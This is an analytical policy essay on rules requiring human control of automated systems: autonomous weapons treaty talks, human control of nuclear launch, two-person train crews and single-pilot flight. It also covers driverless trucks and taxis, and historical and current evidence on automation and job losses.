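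The memorandum also bars companies from disabling models that the military has deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). A company that accepts military work but objects to one function, such as choosing targets, would therefore have to resolve its objection before deployment. CSIS would go further and have the military own the software that coordinates its drones, partly so that no chief executive can decide to interrupt it.

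### Software that recommends targets

Unlike the campaigners, CSIS wants the United States to move faster on autonomy, but it has noticed a gap that their treaty would also have. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, yet people still apply the term mainly to the drone or missile. CSIS would extend the term to any software that can select and engage targets without further intervention, including software that directs many drones from a distance.

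Even this wider definition leaves out systems that draw up a list of targets for a person to approve. Stop Killer Robots, which gives Israel's Lavender as an example, accepts that the treaty it seeks would not cover such systems. It still warns that they risk automation bias and a "smoke screen" over who is responsible. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that some reviewers had spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to check that the target was male. Israel's military replied that Lavender was only a database and that analysts examined each target independently.

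If the officers were right, the people reviewing the list had only nominal control, even though no autonomous weapon was involved. A treaty limited to weapons that act alone would encourage armies to add a quick human approval, as data protection law encourages companies to do. Requiring that reviewers have independent evidence and enough time would protect people on such a list more than widening the definition of a weapon.

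### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Their latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Jurist reports that the parties gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument on these weapons. The parties postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding.

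Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They had asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft within a year, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. France and Germany had joined a call for a strict negotiating mandate in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. At the conference, France suggested a mix of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument". In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) cites two EU diplomats who said the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted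 binding rules.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the draft's wording grew weaker in the last hours. At about 2 a.m. it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 the draft contained neither.

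Russia argued that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. It also cited its earlier paper calling for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The Guardian reported that the US largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with the laws of war.

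Russia is partly right. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also thinks that existing law restricts autonomous weapons and prohibits some of them. But the ICRC's submission to the UN Secretary-General adds that this law does not "hold all the answers" and that states disagree about what it requires. If each army interprets the law for itself, the most cautious armies will be the most restricted.

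A better argument for voluntary norms is that the main military powers might accept them, whereas a treaty without those powers would mostly bind states that weren't building the weapons. Stop Killer Robots replies that a clear treaty sets a standard even for states outside it. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines partly supports both sides. Most countries joined and destroyed millions of mines, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, decided to leave.

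Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). That description is generous. The experts now have a deadline, but the UN Secretary-General had wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026 (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*), and any state can still block a binding text in 2028.

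### Nuclear launch

The narrowest rule on human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision. The following month the United States enacted a defence law making it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

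Neither text bars computers from nuclear forces, which rely on them for early warning and communications. The affirmation is a political statement that provides for no inspections, does not include Russia, and does not legally bind Biden's successors. The American law declares a policy but sets no penalty. Still, leaders have an unusual reason to keep this rule, because it protects their own authority over the weapons.

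Requiring a human to make the final decision may not be enough. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He was assessing a warning rather than deciding whether to launch, and the 2024 affirmation does not mention assessing warnings. If software had passed the warning straight to a leader with a few minutes to respond, a human would still have made the decision, but based on false information. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy was broader in this respect, with a commitment to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it.

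### Whether machines would obey the law better

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot does not panic, take revenge or shoot early to protect itself. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating non-combatants. Fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

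Stop Killer Robots answers that people once made similar claims for landmines and cluster munitions. This is a weak reply, because a machine with good sensors might be able to tell a soldier from a child, which a mine cannot do. The coalition also argues that machines do not understand context, but that argument could weaken as AI improves.

One of the ICRC's stronger replies is that enemies hack weapons, feed them false signals and disguise targets, so a good record in tests may not last in war. It also maintains that identifying a lawful target involves values that nobody can fully reduce to a formula. This is clearest for proportionality. No set of past cases contains the correct number of civilian deaths to accept for destroying a bridge, so a person has to make that judgement and be accountable for it.

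Armies could gain some of what Arkin wants without letting machines choose whom to kill. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that blocks any strike that would break preprogrammed rules. In a weapon whose targets a person selects, it could stop an angry soldier from firing on an ambulance but could not start an attack itself. The machine would check the person, as Fitts and colleagues proposed for air traffic control.

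This would not help if an autonomous weapon proved safer for civilians than any system involving a person. Someone who supports the ban on autonomous weapons that target people only because machines make mistakes should then be willing to lift it, as an equivalence test would allow. Those who support it because they believe a machine should never select a person to kill would have to accept the additional deaths. The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots use both arguments and have not had to choose between them because nobody has shown that such a weapon exists.

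### Whether speed makes control impossible

CSIS argues that people cannot handle the amount of data or the pace of decisions in modern war. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and it can take three to six people to conduct a strike with one small drone. Jamming can also cut the link between a drone and its operator. CSIS concludes that more autonomous software is the only solution, and that "deliberating" will not enable the United States to match Russia's learning.

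This is correct for incoming missiles, and both the Red Cross proposal and the American directive already let supervised defences fire without approval for each shot. Other fast machines work under similar rules. Industry standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for supervision and for deactivation or a fail-safe (ICRC, 2019).

Jamming is a harder problem because a supervisor who has lost contact with a weapon cannot stop it. Its users then have to control it before launch, by limiting it to a short flight over a small area without civilians and fitting a device that disables it when the time limit expires. These limits will often be impossible to meet in a town, and an army that kept to them would have to use another weapon or call off the attack.

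Operators are scarce mostly because of cost. A man walking across a field moves much more slowly than a missile, so the decision to kill him is rushed mainly when one operator has too many drones to direct. An army could limit the number of drones per operator, much as a law could limit a reviewer's caseload, but that would reduce the number of attacks it could launch. No army wants to accept that limit alone, which is a reason for a rule that applies to all armies.

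A common rule would be hard to enforce because, as Stop Killer Robots acknowledges, it is difficult to verify which of a weapon's functions are autonomous and to what degree. A drone that waits for approval can look like one that does not, and a software update might turn the first into the second. The difficulty of verification is a more serious objection to a treaty than speed. States could reduce the problem by requiring weapons to record every human command, so investigators could check after a strike whether a person had chosen the target.

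## Separating safety from job protection in transport crews

Railway workers, pilots and truck drivers who ask for a rule requiring a person on board usually have jobs to lose, unlike campaigners against autonomous weapons. Neither their interest in keeping those jobs nor an employer's interest in saving wages makes a safety claim false. The rule is easier to judge than anyone's motives. Someone deciding on it can ask what task the extra person performs, what evidence there is that the task needs that person, and whether the rule would lapse once a machine did the task equally well.

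Some crew rules are job reservation, meaning they protect a post even when there is no good case for its task. American unions kept firemen on locomotives long after diesel engines had eliminated the work of shoveling coal. Contracts and state "full-crew" laws required the firemen, and the unions gave them the new task of keeping a second lookout, although a brakeman was often already in the cab. In 1963 a federal arbitration board let railroads phase out most firemen on freight and yard diesels. Some state laws lasted longer because they named a post instead of a task, so they still applied after steam engines were gone.

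### What a freight conductor does

Today's dispute over train crews is much harder to settle. The average American crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's federal appeals ruling in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The engineer drives, while the conductor is in charge of the train and its cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with mechanical trouble. Railroads want to run some trains with only the engineer on board.

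"Safety" covers several of the conductor's tasks, and each has a different substitute.

| Task | Possible substitute | What the substitute lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the train if the engineer collapses | An alerter, which sounds alarms and then brakes if the engineer touches nothing for a set time | It reacts only after a period of inactivity |
| Catch excessive speed or a missed signal | Positive train control, which brakes the train automatically | It has outages, and it prevents only certain kinds of accident |
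| Set hand brakes and fix faults along the train | A conductor who drives to the train by road | The engineer has to wait |
| Unblock a road crossing, or help after an accident | The same conductor, with an emergency plan | An ambulance may have to wait too |
| Keep a tired engineer alert and question her decisions | None in ordinary use | |

The alerter is the most convincing replacement. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), the rule that the court reviewed, treats it as a way to stop a train whose only crew member has collapsed. At low speeds, about two minutes can pass before an alerter starts its warnings, which is slow but far better than having no alerter. Positive train control also does part of the conductor's work, but the agency listed eight of the conductor's safety functions that the system does not perform.

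The need to set hand brakes is the strongest reason for a second crew member. The Federal Railroad Administration does not allow air brakes alone to hold an unattended train, so it argues that a lone engineer cannot secure a train with hand brakes without breaking its rules. A conductor in a truck could set the hand brakes but would first have to reach the train, and some American freight trains are now nearly three miles long.

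### Lac-Mégantic

The campaign for two-person crews draws much of its force from a disaster in Quebec. In July 2013 an engineer working alone parked a train of crude oil on a slope for the night and went to a hotel. He had set seven hand brakes and was relying on the locomotive's air brakes to help hold the train. Canadian investigators later estimated that it needed at least 17 hand brakes. Firefighters shut down the locomotive after a fire in its engine. The air brakes then slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

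A second person in the cab could not have stopped the runaway train, because the crew would have left for the night. A second person might have set more brakes, or objected to setting so few. The Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the accident, but they did not find that it made no difference. The accident is weak evidence for a crew rule and stronger evidence for rules about parking oil trains on hills.

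That December, an oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, and members of a multi-person crew performed a different task, helping to keep the fire from spreading. The American regulator first cited this as a reason for two-person crews, then decided in 2019 that one person with a well-planned emergency procedure could have managed the same response. Neither accident showed how a crew of a different size would have performed, so people could draw either conclusion from it.

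### Similar evidence, opposite rules

In 2016 the agency proposed a minimum crew of two, with exceptions. It admitted it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe, and relied mainly on the two accidents and six research reports about how crews share mental work. In 2019 it withdrew the proposal because its accident data did "not establish that one-person operations are less safe". It also tried to stop states from setting their own crew sizes.

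The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, threw out the withdrawal in 2021. It held that the agency had in effect authorised one-person crews nationwide, and that a lack of data could not justify doing so either. The agency started again and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of which favoured a rule. It issued the current rule in April 2024.

Trains must now have two crew members by default. A large railroad that wants to run trains with one must submit a risk assessment and show that its plan would be "as safe or safer" than a two-person crew. The public then has 60 days to comment, and the agency normally decides within 120 days of receiving the request. An approved railroad must report on safety every year. Smaller railroads need only notify the agency and follow safety requirements that include an alerter. They can then continue one-person operations that were at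 least two years old when the rule took effect, even with hazardous cargo, and start new ones without such cargo.

The Federal Railroad Administration still had no statistics showing that two-person crews were safer than one-person crews. It wrote that it described the rule's benefits only in words because it lacked the data to put a monetary value on them. It expected the rule to prevent at least one foreseeable kind of accident, in which a lone engineer becomes unresponsive on a train without an alerter, "even if the type of accident foreseen has not yet occurred".

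The main change between 2019 and 2024 was in the burden of proof. In 2019, supporters of a rule had to show that one-person crews were less safe, and they could not. Since 2024, a large railroad has had to show that a one-person crew is at least as safe, which is also hard. A lack of evidence therefore now counts against the railroads instead of the unions.

### The ruling of August 2026

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule, and on 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote for the majority that an agency does not need "gold-standard quantitative data" before it acts. She quoted an earlier opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee". Major rail accidents are rare and can be catastrophic, so a regulator seeking statistical certainty would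 have to wait for a substantial number of crashes.

The majority accepted four reasons for caution: longer trains and more accidents caused by human error, research on the mental demands of the work, the newness of positive train control, and testimony from people who work on or near trains. One former engineer described a small child on the track who did not react to the horn or bell. His conductor saved the child by running out onto the nose of the locomotive to give a visible warning. Such stories show that a second person sometimes saves a life, but they don't show how often this happens or how often two people in a cab distract each other.

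Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, arguing that the agency had reached the opposite conclusion from largely the same evidence without explaining why. The rate of accidents caused by human error had risen by 41% between 2013 and 2022, from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train-miles, but the agency had not connected the rise to crew size. Nearly all trains on big railroads already had two people on board, so the rise may be better evidence of the failings of two-person crews. The evidence of longer trains came from a study of the years 2008 to 2017, and a report on new technology dated from 2009, so neither described a change since 2019.

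Branch was also right about wages. The agency estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, but it left out the wages of second crew members whom railroads would otherwise not have employed. It reasoned that a railroad could avoid that cost by winning approval for one-person trains. But its lawyer said at the hearing that the agency expected two-person crews to remain the general rule, which means most railroads would keep paying those wages. The majority answered that the law did not require the agency to count costs this way, and that the railroads had offered no good estimate of their own.

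The decision settles little about safety, because judges in such cases ask only whether an agency acted reasonably, a standard the court called "exceedingly deferential". Branch noted that the Ninth Circuit had no doubt that the agency could drop its 2016 proposal. The agency could therefore probably have defended in court a decision to have no crew rule, as long as it did not stop states from setting their own.

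### The railroads' case and the unions'

The Association of American Railroads argues that regulators have studied crew size for more than 15 years and never found data showing that two people are safer. The association quotes the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, as saying it has seen many in which both members of a two-person crew made mistakes. It wants to station conductors in trucks along the line, so they could reach a broken-down train by road instead of walking its length, and work more regular hours.

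The association also wants to leave staffing to collective bargaining, which reduced crews from five to two. This is a good argument only if the second person makes no difference to safety, because then only the railroad and its workers have much at stake. Otherwise, a union could trade away the protection of people who have no part in the bargaining, like the residents of Lac-Mégantic, for a pay rise.

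SMART-TD, the union that represents many conductors, replies that an alerter helps only after the engineer is incapacitated, whereas a conductor can stop an emergency from getting worse. The union is now fighting requests from two short lines, the Georgia Central and the First Coast, to move the conductor into a road vehicle that shadows the train. It asks what distance counts as "close proximity," what happens when traffic delays the conductor, and how the conductor can safely use a radio while driving. These are good questions about a specific task, and the railroads should answer them with measured arrival times.

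SMART-TD weakens its case when it says that "nothing can substitute" for a certified conductor and engineer in the cab. If that were true, no evidence could satisfy the "as safe or safer" test, and the rule the union defends would in effect reserve jobs. The railroads similarly weaken their case when they call the approval standard "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice" while saying that one person is just as safe. Their complaint would be fair, however, if the agency refused good applications.

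Better data may already exist. According to the Association of American Railroads, 420 short lines run with one person in the locomotive, while the regulator had counted seven. Even if the true number is somewhere in between, researchers could compare those railroads with similar ones that use two people. Short lines run slower and shorter trains, so the results would not apply to a three-mile oil train, but they would be more informative than anecdotes.

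### From three in the cockpit to two

Aviation had much the same dispute a generation earlier and settled it with evidence. Jet airliners of the 1960s often carried a flight engineer, who managed the fuel, electrical and hydraulic systems from a separate panel. By 1980 manufacturers were automating that work and designing aircraft for two pilots. The pilots' union wanted a third crew member and threatened to strike. Some airlines, including United, had already agreed to put a third pilot in Boeing 737s, which regulators had certified to fly with two.

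President Reagan appointed a task force, and the union agreed to accept its findings. In July 1981 it reported that safety did not justify a third crew member in the new generation of airliners. It could compare years of flights by two-person and three-person crews, and it found no sign in the accident records that the third person made jets safer. Airlines adopted two-pilot aircraft, and flying kept getting safer, although better engines, navigation and training contributed a lot to that.

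By 1981, new equipment had taken over the third crew member's specific task, and airlines had been flying with both crew sizes. Campaigners who cite that year as proof that pilots always raise false alarms overlook how much these two conditions helped. Nobody has comparable records of large airliners flown by one pilot.

### One pilot awake, one asleep

Long flights carry extra pilots so that some can sleep while two remain at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, which would let airlines carry fewer pilots. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined the idea for EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They drew on a survey of pilots, interviews with industry, earlier research and two simulator experiments, and concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can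 currently not be demonstrated".

When a pilot becomes incapacitated, the colleague in the next seat notices. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, noticing took between 30 seconds and four minutes, averaging about 90 seconds. A machine would have to do as well, and Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Eye trackers can measure drowsiness but may fail in poor light or when a pilot wears sunglasses. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that is much slower than 90 seconds and impossible on a cargo flight.

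A companion study, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), cites American records for 1980 to 1989. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all in aircraft with a single pilot. On scheduled airline flights there were 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. This is unusually direct evidence that a second pilot saves lives. However, the single-pilot aircraft of the 1980s were small and lacked the systems that can now land some light aircraft automatically. The new proposal would also keep a second pilot on board, though asleep.

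The sleeping pilot may not be much help at first, because earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. In the simulator, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. But few crews took part, and the rested pilot had already woken and returned to the cockpit before the fire began. Pilots also found it hard to follow a procedure that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time, especially when that pilot was the captain.

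Pilots check each other's work. In one simulator run, a lone pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong airport for an emergency landing, and the crew found the mistake only when the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. In the fatigue experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off.

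Some obstacles are more basic. In the simulator concept, the pilot flying alone had to stay strapped in for 150 minutes, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits to the toilet. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has perhaps 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

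Pilots' unions have an obvious interest in this result, but the case for two pilots does not depend on trusting them, because each task is specified and some are quantified. Supporters of the change can fairly note that European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes. This leaves the other pilot effectively alone, but for a much shorter time than under the proposed change, and with the colleague within reach.

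Rutten and colleagues repeatedly note that manufacturers "have not provided details" of the systems that are supposed to detect incapacitation and support the lone pilot. Their conclusion therefore means that nobody has shown the arrangement to be safe enough, and leaves open whether a good system exists. Requiring manufacturers to prove equivalence gives them a reason to disclose how their equipment works, whereas secrecy would help them if the regulator had to prove danger.

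### Driverless trucks and cars

The Teamsters, the American union that represents many truck drivers, have backed bills to keep a trained person in driverless vehicles, and have argued openly for both safety and jobs. One of these bills, California's AB 316, would have required a human operator on board any autonomous vehicle weighing more than about 10,000 pounds. The legislature passed it in 2023, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, and he vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024. The sponsors then proposed a narrower bill, AB 33, on driverless deliveries.

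AB 316 would have kept the operator in the truck at least until the state's vehicle agency had reported, after several years, on how the technology performed and how it affected public safety and employment in trucking. The employment figures would be irrelevant to a rule meant only to protect safety. Newsom separated the two subjects when he vetoed the bill, saying that the vehicle agency could already regulate safety and asking the state's labour agency to work on job losses.

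The bills were vague about what the operator would do. People are bad at watching software drive for hours, as the death of Elaine Herzberg showed. Truck drivers have other duties that are easier to test. American rules require them to put warning triangles on the road soon after a breakdown, which a truck with nobody aboard cannot do. Aurora, a driverless trucking company, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. Federal regulators refused in December 2024, partly for lack of data, then allowed Aurora to use the lights temporarily in October 2025. This dispute is more useful than one over whether trucks "need a human", because an experiment can show whether approaching drivers notice the lights.

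In spring 2025, Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, but said the observer would not drive. A law requiring a human operator could lead companies to pay for many such observers, who have no task at all.

The best crash data come from Waymo's cars. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published a comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, and serious crashes were few enough to leave a wide margin of error, but the differences are too large to dismiss. The data can't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because Americans suffer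 roughly 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, and human drivers would have been expected to cause fewer than one over the distance studied.

Critics say that operator rules lead to more deaths. In *The New York Times* in December 2025, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compared Waymo's record to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment plainly works. His case is strong for city taxis. An operator rule would let the software keep driving but add a wage to every trip, so there would be fewer driverless taxis and people would take more trips with human drivers, who crash more. The case is much weaker for trucks, which were the subject of the two vetoed bills. A loaded truck can weigh twenty times as much as a car and takes far longer to stop, and driverless trucks have covered only a small fraction of the taxis' distance. A legislature could reasonably require operators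 in heavy trucks for now, but not in taxis.

### What the equivalence test can settle

The American train rule and the European pilot study both apply an equivalence test, in which the second person stays until someone proves that one is enough. This helps show what people want, because anyone who cares only about safety should accept the machine once it passes. People who still object have some other reason, such as protecting their jobs, and can argue for it openly. Dockworkers at American ports already do this when they bargain for contracts that restrict automation.

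Which side should carry the burden is a separate choice that should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. The case for putting it on the operator is strongest when a failure could kill many bystanders, the company holds most of the information, and the change is hard to reverse. An airliner with one pilot meets all of these conditions. A short line that hauls gravel at 20 miles an hour meets few of them, so the American rule sensibly lets it just notify the regulator. Letting small railroads carry hazardous cargo with a one-person crew after only two years of experience is harder to defend, because two years without an accident are almost no evidence about the risk of disasters that happen once in decades.

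The equivalence test also ignores cost. Suppose railroads could do without 10,000 conductors who each cost $120,000 a year, or $1.2 billion in total. Given the value American transport regulators place on preventing a death, the conductors would have to prevent roughly 100 deaths a year to justify their wages on safety grounds alone. Derailments and collisions between trains kill far fewer Americans than that in a normal year, though a single disaster in a city could kill more and destroy a lot of property. The test would keep the conductors even if they prevented only one death a decade. People may want that standard for trains full of chlorine, but a government that wants it for every train should disclose the cost.

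### How the test can freeze practice

A rule that requires proof before crews can be reduced may also prevent the trials needed to produce that proof. Big American railroads run their main lines with two-person crews, so they have no record of running long trains with one person, and they need approval before they can start building that record. Freight trains in much of Europe run with a single driver, but they are far shorter.

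If accidents happen at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so it takes about 3/r miles without an accident to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than r. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, used this reasoning to estimate that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. For the rate of human-error accidents on American railways in 2022, the same calculation gives about 2.2 million train-miles without such an accident.

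A one-person operation exactly as safe as the current operation would average three accidents over that distance, and would have only a 5% chance of having none. So an operator that is only as safe will nearly always fail a strict statistical test, and only one that is considerably safer is likely to pass. Medical researchers avoid this problem by setting a margin in advance, as in the Swedish mammography trial. The approval standard for American trains has no margin, so the agency will have to rely on written risk assessments and its own judgement. That gives the railroads some reason to fear that it will always find the evidence insufficient.

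Driverless taxis avoided this problem because nobody imposed the test in full. Arizona and California let companies test with a person at the wheel and then remove that person before anyone had proved equivalence. Waymo could accumulate its 56.7 million driverless miles only because the states allowed this. The public bore some of the risk. In October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a rival company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks.

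Regulators can get much of the same evidence with less danger by testing one task at a time. Pilots collapse in flight too rarely for a trial of affordable size to include enough cases, but a simulator can stage a hundred collapses and time how long a detector takes to register each one, against a benchmark of 90 seconds. While trains still carry a conductor, a railroad can send another by road to trains that stop unexpectedly and record when that conductor arrives. The Georgia Central's plan could become a useful trial of this kind if the regulator set a maximum distance, required location records from both the train and the truck, and made the approval expire unless the results were good.

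Tests of single tasks will miss anything the crew does that nobody thought to list, such as a conductor running out onto the front of the locomotive. A regulator can allow for that by first permitting smaller crews only on quiet lines without dangerous cargo, then extending the permission as the record grows. It should also record how many crew members were in the controlling cab at the time of an accident. The railroads' accident form had a field for the number on the train but none for the number in the cab, and in 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board asked the Federal Railroad Administration to add one.

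## Answering the loss of work

Requiring human control of a machine does not prevent it from putting people out of work. At a container terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, cranes travel part of the way with no human input, and a worker watching a video feed lifts and places each container. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* explains that employers can assign one worker several of these cranes, whereas a traditional crane needs at least one operator of its own. If each worker handled four, a person would still control every lift, satisfying a rule that requires human control, but the terminal would need only a quarter of its operators.

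California's SB 947 has a similar gap. It makes employers check a machine's output before using it to dismiss someone. An employer that closes a department because software can do the work has probably not relied on any output about the people in it, so it has nothing to check. People who object to losing their work need a remedy for that loss, such as money, another job or more time to find one.

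### Ricardo changes his mind

The usual answer to the loss of work is that displaced workers will find other jobs. The English economist David Ricardo once gave this answer, but he called it a mistake in a chapter he added in 1821 to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had reasoned that if a machine quadrupled the output of stockings while demand only doubled, some stocking makers would lose their jobs, but their employers would still have the capital that had paid their wages and would use it to hire people to make something else.

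His example is an employer with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays workers who produce food and other necessities. One year the employer has half the workers build a machine instead.

| | Before | Year of building | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available for wages | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Employer's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

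In Ricardo's example, an employer has a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500 at the end of the year in which the machine is built. After he takes his usual £2,000 for himself, only £5,500 is left for wages, so he has to let more than half of his workers go. His profit is the same as before, so he has no reason to mind. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

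The result depends on the employer building the machine suddenly, with money that would otherwise have paid wages. Ricardo admitted that this was a simplification. He thought that in practice inventions arrive gradually and owners pay for them mostly out of new savings, which slows the growth of hiring without reversing it. Machines also make goods cheaper, so owners can save more of their income and eventually employ more people.

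Although he accepted the workers' complaint, he still opposed the Luddites' remedy of discouraging machinery. He argued that if one country held machinery back, owners would take their capital abroad, and workers at home would lose all the employment that capital provided instead of some.

### The handloom weavers

The MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) argue in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that Ricardo probably changed his mind because of what was happening to handloom weavers. The evidence is circumstantial. He rejected the same argument in an 1817 letter, entered Parliament in 1819 and joined its committee on the poor laws while the weavers were protesting, but nobody has found a moment when they persuaded him.

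The weavers had earlier gained from automation. Around 1780 it took about 2,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton, and by about 1795 it took 300. The cheap yarn raised demand for weavers, so weaving became a well-paid trade that many former spinners joined. But a handloom weaver's pay then fell from about 240 old pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while prices changed fairly little. Pay in the cotton factories stayed at around 120 pence.

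Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the difference between spinning and weaving to the other work available. Automation can raise the demand for labour if it makes a product so cheap that firms hire more people for the tasks machines can't do, or if it creates new tasks. Mechanical spinning had the first effect. When the power loom arrived, machines had already taken over the neighbouring task of spinning, and no other industry was growing fast enough to absorb the weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson add a political condition, that workers need some power to bargain for a share of the gains. British workers at the time had no legal right to bargain collectively, and most could not vote.

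The power loom explains the later fall in handloom weavers' pay better than the earlier one. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, and some 212,000 handloom weavers, yet average pay across the cotton industry had already fallen by a quarter between 1806 and 1815. Weaving was easy to learn, and people kept joining the trade, which must have pushed pay down. Ricardo gave another cause in his own chapter, where he wrote that soldiers returning from a war compete for work and lower wages. The wars with France ended in 1815. By 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms, enough to be a convincing reason why handloom pay kept falling.

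The claim that work returns in the long run is true of Britain as a whole. Historians mostly agree that real wages rose steadily from the middle or late 1830s. They disagree about the decades before because they use different price indices. But a weaver who was 25 in 1806 was over 50 by the mid-1830s. Acemoglu and Johnson draw on E. P. Thompson's point that the new work was also worse in ways that wages do not reflect. Weavers had worked at home with their families and set their own hours, while factory owners set the hours in the mills and preferred to hire women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily. So the long-run claim is little help in deciding what anyone owes a person who loses a trade at 40.

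### AI and jobs in 2025 and 2026

So far, AI seems to be reducing the hiring of young people more than it is displacing established workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) analyzes records from the largest American payroll company up to September 2025. After adjusting for firm-wide changes, it reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI does the work rather than helping someone do it.

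Researchers in Europe have found something similar. *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that since the end of 2022 French firms' permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. But contracts have been ending less often, and firms that use AI heavily have not shrunk noticeably compared with others. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from the ifo Institute in Munich, also reports that employment has fallen among people starting careers in exposed jobs but has been stable overall.

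Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a wider effect and found no significant rise in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This does not contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from an exposed occupation but is not unemployed.

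Economists disagree about what will happen to call centres, where chatbots can already answer many customers. Fortune (2026) reports that some expect AI to make workers more productive and so raise employment, while others think AI's weaknesses will keep the industry going.

AI may also move work from one country to another. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that labour is easier to trade across countries when language is less of a barrier. The article also cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%. Offshore call centres could gain jobs as a result, but for an agent in Ohio, losing her job to a worker in Manila with better software would be about as bad as losing it to a chatbot.

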